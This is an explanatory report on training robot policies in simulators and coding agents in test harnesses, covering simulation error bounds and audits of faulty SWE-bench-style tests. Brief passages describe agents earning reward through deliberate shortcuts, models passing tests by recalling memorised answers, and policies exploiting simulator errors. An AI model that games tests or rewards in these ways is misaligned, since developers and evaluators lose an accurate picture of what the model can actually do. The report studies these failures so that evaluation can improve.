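The average covers both the random settings and chance events within each run. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy then trains by trial and error in many copies of the simulator at once, each with its own friction, masses and delays. Four thousand copies running at real-time speed produce 167 days of experience every hour.

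To see what randomization can and can't do, suppose a walking robot chooses how hard to push off, and let a be the horizontal push divided by the robot's weight. By Coulomb's law, the foot holds if a is no greater than the coefficient of friction, μ. The robot's reward is a when its foot holds, because a harder push moves it faster, and −1 when it slips and falls. Developers draw μ uniformly from 0.4 to 1.0, and the robot can't sense the friction before it pushes off.

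Pushes up to 0.4 never slip in training. For harder pushes, the average return is

[a(1 − a) − (a − 0.4)] / 0.6,

which falls as a rises. The best policy pushes with exactly 0.4, earns 0.4 every time and never falls in the simulator. On a real floor with μ = 0.3, it falls at the first push. Nothing in the training scores would have warned the developers.

Developers can prevent the fall by widening the range of μ in training. If μ runs from 0.2 to 1.0, the best push drops to 0.2. The robot then stays upright on the real floor, but it pushes half as hard as before on every floor, even though only a quarter of the training floors have a coefficient below 0.4. If the developers had measured the real floor, they could have trained for 0.3 instead.

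Widening the range may not prevent the fall. Suppose a fall earns a reward of 0 instead of −1. The best push is then 0.5 for both ranges, because faster motion on most floors outweighs falls on the rest. With that push, the robot falls on a sixth of the floors in the narrow range and three eighths of those in the wide range, and it falls on the real floor in either case. Domain randomization maximises average reward, so the developers have to penalise rare failures heavily enough to change the best policy.

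The robot could do much better if it adapted to each floor. If it knew each floor's friction, it could push with exactly μ and average 0.6 over the wide range, three times what the cautious policy gets. A real robot can approach this if its policy has a memory, because how a foot slipped a moment ago is evidence of the floor's friction.

OpenAI relied on both ideas in 2019, when it trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. Training began with every simulator setting fixed, and the software widened a setting's range whenever the policy performed well at the edge of that range. The policy had a memory, and it trained on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. A conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn to handle the cube. On the real hand, it solved six of ten cubes that needed 15 turns and two of ten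 with the hardest scrambles. These results showed that a policy trained in simulation could perform a very delicate real task, but not reliably.

Small errors can matter less in walking than in handling objects. A walking robot mostly touches the floor, and it can correct a slightly misplaced foot at the next step, whereas a dropped object may end the attempt. Policies trained by trial and error in simulation have worked on real four-legged robots for years. Le Lidec and colleagues name RaiSim, whose contact method avoids the lift-off error, as one of the first simulators to make this possible.

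### Adding real data and adapting on the robot

Developers can correct some of the remaining errors by mixing real recordings into the training data. If there are 100 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, and each is equally likely to be sampled, the policy trains on a real one about 9% of the time. Developers often sample the real data more heavily, but if they repeat a small set too often, the policy may memorise the objects and lighting in it.

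Training can also continue on the robot itself. Real attempts are slow, so it helps to change as little as possible, for instance by leaving the policy trained in simulation unchanged and learning a small correction to its actions. This fixes only the errors the robot encounters during those attempts.

Some developers train on real data alone and use simulation only to check progress. For *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), Cui, Rayyan and colleagues collected 20,365 human demonstrations, about 23 hours, in 424 environments with a handheld gripper. They also built EgoGym, a fast simulator that runs on MuJoCo and uses 915 object models, random surface textures and distracting objects. They tested the policies in EgoGym throughout training because the usual measure, prediction error on demonstrations held out of training, was a poor guide to real performance.

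The real robot picked up unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places in 83% of 250 attempts. It opened doors and drawers in 81% of 100 attempts and closed them in 96% of 100. A person marked the point to touch before each attempt, but success rates were similar when a vision-language model chose it (81%, 80% and 97%). Few robot studies run this many trials. The results are good evidence for training on varied real demonstrations, but they can't show whether policies trained in simulation would do as well.

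### How small errors compound

Each simulated step will be slightly wrong, however carefully developers fit the simulator, and the next step starts from that result. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how far these errors can distort a policy's value, meaning its expected total discounted reward.

With a discount of 0.99 and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Suppose the absolute differences between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the real ones never add up to more than ε = 0.001. Too much probability on some states means equally too little on others, so the simulator puts at most ε/2, or 0.0005, of the probability on the wrong states.

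If the same policy starts in the same state in reality and in the simulator, we can pair the two runs so that they reach the same next state with probability at least 0.9995. After t steps, they still agree with probability at least 0.9995ᵗ. In the worst case, the first disagreement permanently reduces the reward from 1 to 0.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, construct such a case, which we can picture as a gripper holding a cup. The real gripper never drops the cup and earns 1 at every step, so its value is 100. The simulated gripper drops the cup with probability 0.0005 at each step and can't pick it up again. Its value is

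1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9995) = 95.28.

The error is 4.72, which Lobel and Parr prove is the largest possible for any simulator within the same limit. The original lemma gives 4.95 because it adds another 0.0005 at every step, even for runs that have already diverged. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) uses a simpler form that omits a factor of one half and gives 10. The table is for a simulator that computes rewards correctly.

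| Form of the bound | Formula | Largest value error for ε = 0.001 | For ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | ε / (1 − γ)² | 10 | 500 |
| Original lemma | γε / (2(1 − γ)²) | 4.95 | 248 |
| Lobel and Parr | 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)) | 4.72 | 71 |

The last column shows why the form matters. No value can exceed 100, so an error limit of 248 or 500 gives developers no information, while a limit of 71 is at least within the possible range.

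Errors in the reward affect the value less than errors in the dynamics, because they don't carry over into later steps. An error of 0.001 in every reward changes the value by at most 0.1. Errors in the dynamics matter more in longer tasks. Raising the discount to 0.995 doubles the effective length of the task and raises the original bound to 19.9 out of a possible 200, which doubles the bound on the relative error.

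These limits apply to one fixed policy. Lobel and Parr show that the loss can be twice as large when developers use the simulator to choose a policy. The simulator's estimate may be 4.72 points too low for the best policy and 4.72 points too high for a worse one, so the chosen policy could be 9.4 points worse in reality.

Many robot tasks have a fixed length and a single verdict at the end. For these tasks, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives that the error in the simulated success rate is at most the number of steps times the probability the simulator misplaces per step, plus any error in the verdict. With 200 steps and 0.0005 misplaced per step, the simulated success rate could be wrong by up to ten percentage points even if the verdict is always correct.

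### Why the worst case is rare

Real errors are often much smaller than these limits. The original lemma uses the largest error in any state, including states the policy never reaches. A simulator with very inaccurate physics for a robot lying on its back can still give accurate results for one that stays upright. Jiang averages the error over the states the policy encounters, which is usually a fairer measure.

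The lemma's bound is also the same whether a simulated state is slightly wrong or completely wrong. If a simulator always places a cup a hundredth of a millimetre from where it would really be, the two states never match exactly, and even the tightest bound allows an error of 99 out of 100, although the difference would hardly affect the policy. Jiang shows that errors stay small when nearby states have similar values. If moving the cup by a centimetre changes the value by at most one point, an error of a hundredth of a millimetre per step changes the total by at most about 0.1. A policy that uses observations of the cup to correct the robot's movements helps keep nearby states similar in value.

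This reassurance fails when the robot makes contact with an object. A finger that lands a millimetre too far out may miss the edge of the cup, so two nearly identical states can have very different values. A learned simulator can also go badly wrong when it predicts from its own earlier predictions. Developers usually train such models to keep predicted images close to recorded ones, but Jiang points out that a small image error does not guarantee a small error in the probabilities. He cites earlier work in which learned models drifted into configurations that the real system could never produce.

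Another version of the lemma, in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds a term for how much the tested policy differs from the one that collected the simulator's training data. As training changes the policy, it may lead the robot into situations that are rare in that data, or exploit errors in the simulated physics.

### Training in a learned simulator

A learned simulator can predict what the cameras will see, without hand-written contact physics. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a two-armed robot that grasped mugs, routed ropes and swept up small objects. For each real task, one person spent about six hours recording roughly 600 episodes of unscripted play with the robot and the objects.

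Wang and colleagues first trained a network to compress each 128 × 128 image into a smaller code and reconstruct the image from it. They then trained a second network to predict the next code from recent codes and the robot's actions. Each prediction becomes an input to the next, so errors could build up quickly. To limit this, they added a little noise to the inputs during training, which taught the network to cope with imperfect inputs. The two stages took about 18 hours in total on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor.

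The finished simulator runs at 15 frames per second on a consumer graphics card and stays stable for more than ten minutes, or 9,000 successive predictions. Stable predictions can still be inaccurate, and the comparison of predicted with recorded video covered about 19 seconds. Over that period, the simulator had smaller errors than four competing models.

People then steered the simulated robot to record demonstrations. The researchers trained policies by imitation on 100 demonstrations per task, varying the share of real ones from none to all. They gave partial credit, such as for grasping the mug but not placing it on the plate, so the scores are not success rates. Diffusion Policy, a popular imitation method, averaged 87.9% with only simulated demonstrations and 90.3% with only real ones. ACT, another imitation method, averaged 76.2% with only simulated demonstrations and 73.6% with only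 real ones.

Wang and colleagues call performance comparable across the mixtures. That is fair for these two methods, given only ten real trials per result, but it fits π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, less well. π0.5 scored 73.1% with simulated demonstrations and 88.8% with real ones, and it generally improved as the share of real data grew.

How much effort a simulator saves also depends on how many demonstrations a developer needs. The researchers recorded 600 real episodes per task to build a simulator, then used it to replace 100 real demonstrations. Unscripted play is easier to record than expert demonstrations, and one simulator can be used for many policies and tests. But for a single policy on a single task, collecting the 100 demonstrations directly would probably have been quicker. World models also tend to predict success too often, which could let flawed demonstrations into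 the training set.

### Training in a reconstructed workspace

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) keeps a conventional physics engine and learns only the appearance of the scene. It starts from a short video of the workspace and an instruction such as "put the fruits on the plate". It reconstructs the scene with Gaussian splatting, the technique that NAVSIM v2 uses for streets, and aligns the result with the robot's coordinates. It gets each object's appearance and shape from photographs. The physics engine simulates only the robot, the movable objects and a flat surface, so faults in the reconstructed background can't affect the physics.

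A language model translates the instruction into goals such as "banana on plate", choosing from a fixed list of conditions that the software can check. The software rejects malformed goals, but a well-formed goal that doesn't match the instruction could still produce demonstrations of the wrong task. A planning program then works out grasps and movements and produces 50 successful demonstrations. DREAM creates more from these by moving the objects and adjusting the recorded motion to match. It discards about two thirds of the results because they fail the task or look physically implausible, and renders the rest as the robot's cameras would see them.

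Sato and colleagues used these demonstrations to retrain π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller pretrained model. They compared the retrained models with copies retrained on 100 demonstrations that a person had recorded by steering the real robot. Each entry in the table is the number of successes in 15 trials on the real robot.

| Task and model | 100 human demonstrations | 1,000 DREAM demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
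| Block into bowl, π0.5 | 13 | 14 |
| Block into bowl, SmolVLA | 11 | 12 |
| Two fruits onto plate, π0.5 | 12 | 13 |
| Two fruits onto plate, SmolVLA | 4 | 1 |
| Total out of 60 | 40 | 40 |

DREAM leads by one success in each of the first three rows, which is far too little to show that its demonstrations produce a better policy. The equal totals suggest that ten times as many generated demonstrations can roughly replace the human ones, except perhaps for a small model on a longer task. Using more than 500 generated demonstrations did not improve SmolVLA on the fruit task. The researchers report that the generated motions contain frequent wrist rotations and redundant movements, which helps explain why each generated demonstration is less useful than a human one.

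The stronger argument for DREAM is the time it saves. Preparation takes 36 minutes for the block task and 95 for the fruit task, mostly for planning, and each further demonstration takes a few seconds. Human demonstrations take the same effort every time, so DREAM takes less total time after 73 demonstrations on the first task and 168 on the second. Computers do almost all of the work, although someone still has to film the workspace and calibrate the cameras. The planner always succeeded on the block task but only 62% of the time on the fruit task, so the advantage may shrink as tasks get longer. DREAM is also limited to rigid objects in scenes that hardly change, whereas the Interactive World Simulator can learn how a rope moves from video.

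## Building a test harness for code and auditing its verdicts

A coding agent edits a real program and the harness runs it, so developers don't have to simulate things like friction or other drivers on the road. They put their effort into the tasks instead. Each task needs tests that show whether an edit solved the problem, and training an agent can take thousands of tasks. Writing them all by hand would be slow, so most collections reuse changes that programmers have already made and tested.

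### From a merged change to a training task

Open-source projects keep a public record of their changes, mostly on GitHub. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a patch (a set of edits) in a pull request, usually with new tests for the change. If the project's maintainers approve the patch, they merge it into the main code. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, turned such records from 12 Python projects into tasks for coding agents, and many training collections use the same method.

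The builders restore the project to its state just before the merge. They give the agent this old code and the text of the issue, but not the programmer's patch or its tests. When the agent submits its own patch, the harness applies it and runs two groups of hidden tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, unless the patch has broken something they cover. The patch earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

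Before admitting a task, the builders check that the fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and that all the tests pass with the programmer's own patch, the reference fix. Some repeat the check to catch tests whose results vary from run to run. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs each task in six fresh copies of its environment, two with the starting code and four with the reference solution.

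Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this check shows that an agent can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch earns it or that incorrect patches don't. A test that fails before the fix may still check the wrong behaviour, a problem that Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) raise in *EXECCRITIC* about tests written by agents.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks with false fails. One comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function that the original programmer named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails. The other task comes from sympy, a mathematics library. The programmer's pull request fixed three issues, but the task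 describes only one. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

False passes happen when the tests check too little. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch to pandas, a data-analysis library, that passed every original test but ignored one of the options a user can set.

Ye and colleagues try to avoid such mismatches by starting from existing code instead of a pull request. An AI agent picks a working feature, removes its core and describes what the feature should do. The deleted code becomes the reference solution, and the agent runs it to find the expected outputs. The agent then reviews every check for demands that the description does not support. For instance, a test may require a certain type of error but not the exact wording of the message. This method lets the builders match the tests to the description, but a language model now writes both, so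 one misunderstanding can affect both.

### How far to trust a passing patch

How often a passing patch is correct depends on the agent as well as the tests. Suppose that a share c of all attempts are correct, and that the tests pass a share t of the correct attempts and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of passing patches that are correct is then

ct / (ct + (1 − c)f).

Suppose 30% of an agent's patches are correct (c = 0.3), and the tests pass 90% of correct patches (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). Correct patches that pass then make up 27% of all attempts, and wrong patches that pass make up 14%, so about 66% of the passing patches are correct (27 out of 41). If the same agent gets harder tasks and only 5% of its attempts are correct, correct passes fall to 4.5% of attempts and wrong passes rise to 19%. Only about 19% of the passing patches are then correct (4.5 out of 23.5),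 even though t and f are unchanged.

The table shows what better tests would achieve in each case.

| Correct attempts | Attempts that pass | Passing patches that are correct | The same, if the tests passed half as many wrong attempts | The same, if the tests passed every correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 66% | 79% | 68% |
| 5% | 23.5% | 19% | 32% | 21% |

Removing false fails hardly makes a passing patch more trustworthy. Reducing false passes helps much more, especially on hard tasks.

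Developers often let an agent retry until a patch passes. On the harder tasks, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.765¹⁰, or 93%. But the first patch to pass is no more likely to be correct than any other passing patch, so its chance of being correct is still 19%. The measured solve rate would be 93%, when the agent had correctly solved about 18% of the tasks.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. They accepted programs that passed the original tests and then judged them with much larger test suites. Weaker models produced false passes at a higher rate. Several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited retries.

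Retrying can even lower the share of passing patches that are correct. Suppose half the tasks are like the easier ones above and half like the harder ones. After one attempt per task, 48.8% of the passing patches are correct. If the agent retries until every task has a passing patch, the share drops to 42.5%, because most of the later passes come from the harder tasks. Stroebl and colleagues saw the false-pass rate rise with the number of attempts for this reason, steeply for some models and gradually for others.

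They also calculated when an agent should stop trying. When they assumed that a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct patch does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. These were small exercises and the models are now old, so the limits will have changed, but the argument for a limit still applies to any test that accepts some wrong programs.

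### An audit of SWE-Gym

The error rates above are invented. Zhang and colleagues measured real ones in SWE-Gym, a training collection built from GitHub changes. They used two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, to audit the 2,265 of its 2,438 tasks that were usable and not duplicates. They counted a suspected error only if they could reproduce it by running code.

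To find false fails, both models compared every assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. They had access to the reference fix and the surrounding code, but not to how often agents solved the task. If either model flagged an assertion that might reject a correct patch, coding agents based on each model wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the suspect detail. The agents then ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty if the tests rejected a witness that the model behind it rated as a reasonable reading of the issue.

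The two models reviewed each other's witnesses and debated on 374 tasks, mostly because they disagreed or were unsure. The debates cleared 171 of these tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found false fails in 1,091 (55%) of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions they judged. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128. About half the verdicts involved behaviour not required by the issue. Unstated interfaces (such as function names), exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

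Running a witness proves that the tests reject it, but a language model still decides whether the witness is reasonable. Two researchers therefore labelled a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. For 33 of 45 suspect assertions, both said that neither the issue nor the code settled the detail being checked. In a comparison group of 30 assertions, one researcher said this of only 3 and the other of only 1. A deeper check of 79 tasks that the models had cleared found only two false fails. The 55% is therefore probably somewhat too high, but the audit seems to have missed few faulty tasks.

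Many tasks that look hard are faulty. The researchers had Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of the tasks the model never solved had false fails that the researchers could not repair, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Labels that human annotators had produced for a separate project gave a similar gap (61% against 21%).

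The researchers repaired some faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue. The model then solved these tasks in 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average, while its score on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the hidden test required an exact error message that the issue didn't give. After the researchers added one sentence with the message, the model went from zero passes to seven. Some of the improvement may come from hints, since the text added to another task also revealed which part of the code to change.

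To check for false passes, the researchers examined 1,854 distinct patches that Qwen3.5-9B had written and the tests had accepted. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it wrong and a script proved it broke something. The script had to give the same output on the old code and the reference fix, but a different output on the patch. By this rule, 26% were wrong. Both models judged 37% correct, and the other 37% were undetermined.

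The true share of wrong patches could be well above 26%, because the rule misses patches that fix only part of the issue. It could also be lower, because two human checkers reviewed 15 of the false-pass verdicts, and one agreed with only 10 and the other with 12. Wrong patches were common on both easy and hard tasks, so developers can't avoid them by choosing easier or harder tasks.

The audit cost at least $1.30 per task. Claude's first rating, before anyone ran a witness, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched on 95%, so a cheaper version of the audit might be enough to find false fails. Nobody has tested whether training on tasks chosen this way works as well.

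### Which wrong verdicts affect training

Whether a wrong verdict affects the policy depends on how it learns. Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO, a widely used method that compares several attempts at the same task. With eight attempts, the advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If two of the eight pass, each of those gets an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. If all eight fail or all pass, every advantage is zero and the task doesn't change the policy. Researchers say a group with mixed results "carries gradient", meaning it changes the policy.

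A test that rejects every reasonable patch therefore wastes computing time but does little harm. During training on the original tasks, faulty tasks that the model had never solved made up 11.1% of the groups, but only 0.9% of the groups that produced a gradient. Faulty tasks that it sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the tasks and 19.5% of the groups that produced a gradient.

One of these tasks is to make pandas warn users that a way of loading data will stop working. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the original programmer's exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed and got +0.75. Four others failed only because of the wording and got −0.25, the same as the attempts with other faults, so the policy was learning to recall a sentence from pandas rather than to fix the issue.

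To see how common this was, the researchers removed the suspect assertions and reran the tests on the failed attempts. They could do this fully for 20 of the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, and 30% of the failed attempts on those tasks then passed.

Developers often drop tasks that the model never solves. In this sample, that simple filter would leave most of the harmful errors in place. It would remove 40% of the faulty tasks, but those tasks hardly affect training because they produced only 4% of the gradient-carrying groups that came from faulty tasks.

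False passes also affect training. Whenever another attempt at the same task fails, the wrong patch gets the same positive advantage as a correct one, whether the agent made a mistake or deliberately took a shortcut.

### Whether better verdicts produce better agents

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set. The original and audited sets had the same share of never-solved tasks and nearly the same average pass rate. The researchers tested the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened by hand, and on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. They left out the Verified tasks they used to choose when to stop training. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved a task.

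| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, training on the original tasks gave no improvement. Replacing the never-solved tasks did not give the same benefit as the audit.

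With three runs per set, each of these gains is less than two standard errors, so neither is convincing alone. The average over both benchmarks is stronger evidence, because every run on the audited set improved more than any run on the original set. The gain could come from removing false fails, or from replacing impossible tasks with hard ones that the model could learn from, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations. It also covers only one small model. Both benchmarks also contain faulty tests, and a policy that has learned to guess unstated names might do better on those.

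The researchers also tried to reduce false passes by turning the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests, which covered 143 of the 512 audited tasks. Training with the new tests made no detectable difference to the benchmark scores (−0.1 and +1.1 points). During training, the reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower than before. However, the drop was about the same when the researchers applied the new tests to patches from a policy that had never trained with them. The lower reward therefore came almost entirely from stricter marking, and the policy had barely changed its behaviour.

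False passes may still be harmful despite this null result. The new tests caught only about a quarter of them, mainly because most tasks received no new tests. The benchmarks also pass some wrong patches, so their scores could not show whether the policy wrote fewer of them.

Other studies do report gains from filtering or stronger tests. Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 tasks that had passed all their checks. It scored higher than after training on about 8,000 unchecked tasks, by 0.59 points on SWE-bench Pro, 4.59 on the DeepSWE benchmark and 4.49 on 200 further CodeMidas tasks. The checks removed tasks with unstable tests, leaked solutions or wrong verdicts, but also tasks that a strong model always or never solved, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from correct verdicts. The 200 CodeMidas tasks came from the same process as the checked training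 set, which may favour that set.

Zhang and colleagues discuss two more studies. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reported gains from filtering out low-quality tasks. A project called Arctic-SWE reported a gain from strengthening tests, based on single runs with 4,889 tasks whose tests it had found too loose. Zhang and colleagues added tests to only 143 tasks, which may explain why their results differed. Together, these studies make it likely that checking tasks before training is worthwhile, but the evidence that stronger tests alone improve an agent is still weak.

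### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

Harnesses used only for evaluation have the same faults, even after careful screening. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score had reached 80.9% and progress had slowed, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details that a correct patch doesn't need, and in 18.8% the tests checked functions that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other problems.

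About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, have these flaws. If they are all impossible to solve from the description alone, an honest agent can't score much above 84%. OpenAI did not look for flaws in the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so its audit provides little evidence about false passes. Zhang and colleagues cite separate work in which a fifth of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified failed stronger tests.

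GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as nearly impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Tests with unstated requirements reward models for having seen the answer in training, so rising scores may partly reflect memorization.

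In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and 249 (34.1%) were broken according to their reviews. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

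Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of its tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may come from lucky guesses or memory, and others from tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the whole set, which put unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That fits OpenAI's higher figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

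OpenAI traces many of these faults to the source of the tasks. People write issues and pull requests for colleagues, who can ask questions, and they write the tests for one particular change. OpenAI hopes experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. It also says today's models make such audits much cheaper.

### What maintainers reject

Even a test suite without these faults would check only part of what a project wants from a change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' decisions. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, hired four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models and decide whether they would merge each one. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't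 know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had merged. They accepted only 68%, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

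The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The first two are ordinary false passes, which better tests could catch. Poor quality covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards, which the tests were not meant to check. Newer models' patches often had fewer basic failures but were still rejected for poor quality. When Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, many patches failed the quality review instead of the tests, and the share accepted hardly rose.

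These results don't measure what agents could achieve. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet.

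METR's maintainers also looked at 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a false fail in only one task. OpenAI's 59.4% is the share of tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, among tasks that a strong model struggled with, while METR counted correct patches that the tests had actually rejected. A faulty test doesn't cause a false fail if the patch is wrong anyway, as most failed patches from weaker models probably were. METR's sample is also small, and one in 27 is consistent with a rate as high as 19%.

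### Requirements that tests rarely encode

The rejections for quality involve requirements that are hard to express as a test. Readability is the easiest to check, because a program can measure line length, comments and naming. Stroebl and colleagues did this for the short exercises and found that false passes were less readable than correct solutions on every measure. But code that follows the formatting rules can still be hard to understand.

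Design is harder to test. A patch may duplicate a function from elsewhere in the project, or handle one special case without fixing the underlying cause. Either patch can still pass every test. A reviewer who knows the project would see the problem, but the reward would not reflect it. An agent trained only on hidden tests also has no reason to write tests of its own, although maintainers normally expect them with a change.

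Security differs because an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a patch builds a database query by pasting in whatever name the user types. It will pass tests with ordinary names, but an attacker could type a fragment of a database command and read other people's data. Ordinary tests check a few examples of correct use, while security requires that no input can do harm. Stroebl and colleagues note that in software where security matters, a false pass can do far more harm than a correct patch does good. They calculate that a weak agent may then do best to submit nothing.

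Upkeep depends on what happens after the tests have run. A patch that relies on an outdated library or makes two parts of a program depend on each other may work well for months, until somebody needs to change it. Maintainers try to predict such problems when they review a patch, so their judgement captures some of what the tests miss. But METR's maintainers never had to maintain the patches they accepted, and none of the audits above measured security or tracked a patch once it was in use.

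## Checking a simulator against real trials

METR checked coding tests by asking project maintainers to judge patches, most of which had passed those tests. Developers can check a simulator similarly, by running the same policies in the simulator and in reality and comparing the results. Real trials are slow, so the comparison can cover only a few policies and situations, and its value depends on how well the developers choose them.

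### How to set up the comparison

Developers start by choosing several policies of varied quality, because if the policies are all about equally good, luck obscures any agreement between simulated and real results. Suppose every policy has the same true success rate in the simulator as in reality, and developers run each policy 25 times in both. If the true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the measured rates will have a correlation of about 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. If the true rates average 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation will be only about 0.25, because luck alone typically shifts a rate measured over 25 trials by almost 9 points.

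Including a very bad policy in the comparison can also make a simulator look better than it is, because almost any simulator will rank that policy below a good one. Developers therefore need to test policies spread across the range of quality they care about.

In a paired trial, researchers run the same policy in the simulator and in reality under the same starting conditions, including the objects, their positions, the camera angles, the instruction and the time limit. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60 of 100 trials in both. The successes may come from the same 60 starting positions. But if the two sets of results are unrelated, the policy will succeed from about 24 positions only in the simulator and from another 24 only in reality. The success rates are identical in both cases, so only paired trials reveal that the simulator in the second case is useless for finding the positions where the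 policy fails.

A real robot may hold a cup on one attempt and drop it on the next from the same position. Developers can repeat some of the real trials to find out how much of the disagreement between the simulator and those trials comes from chance.

Finally, developers compare success rates, rankings and kinds of failure between the simulated and real trials. A simulated arm that knocks over a cup and a real arm that never reaches it have both failed, but the two failures need different fixes. Developers can also use paired trials to correct a simulated success rate.

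### Measuring agreement

Suppose N policies have real success rates x₁ to x_N and simulated success rates y₁ to y_N, with averages x̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The line can have any slope and starting point, so halving every simulated success rate leaves r unchanged.

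The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy i, we find the policies that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and take the largest real difference in success rate:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, over policies j that the simulator misranks relative to i

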